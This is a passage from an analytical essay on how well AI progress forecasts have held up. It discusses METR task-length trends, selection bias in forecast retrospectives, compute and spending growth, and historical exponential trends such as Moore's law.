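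The recent trend therefore predicted better than the long-run trend, though it was based on far less data. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objected that even the long-run trend in the original paper had few data points. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If it does, forecasters who extrapolate the most recent trend because that worked in 2025 will overestimate growth.

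The record also contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. Reasoning models and agents raised nearly every quantity in Todd's table, so the six misses are closer to one surprise than to six. People also tend to revisit forecasts that turned out well. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario gets detailed retrospectives because much of it came true, while most other forecasts from that year get none.

Eighteen months also covers only a small part of a scaling curve. If compute doubles every nine months, it grows fourfold in eighteen months, about a hundredfold over the five years that *What 2026 Looks Like* covered, and about ten-thousandfold over a ten-year forecast.

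Trends may also have held because companies paid to keep them going. Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026) calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* design documents because they describe what companies with enormous budgets are already trying to build. Money alone doesn't guarantee success, as OpenAI's two-year stall in pretraining shows. But exponential progress has so far needed exponential spending, so forecasters looking to 2040 have to assume either that the spending can continue or that something else can replace it.

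Exponential forecasts have a mixed record over longer periods. Lovely notes that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for roughly half a century before slowing to about three years per doubling. Recht gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which extended exponential population growth and wrongly predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Moore's law is the usual precedent for AI forecasts, but it is famous because it lasted, so it is weak evidence of how often such trends last for decades.
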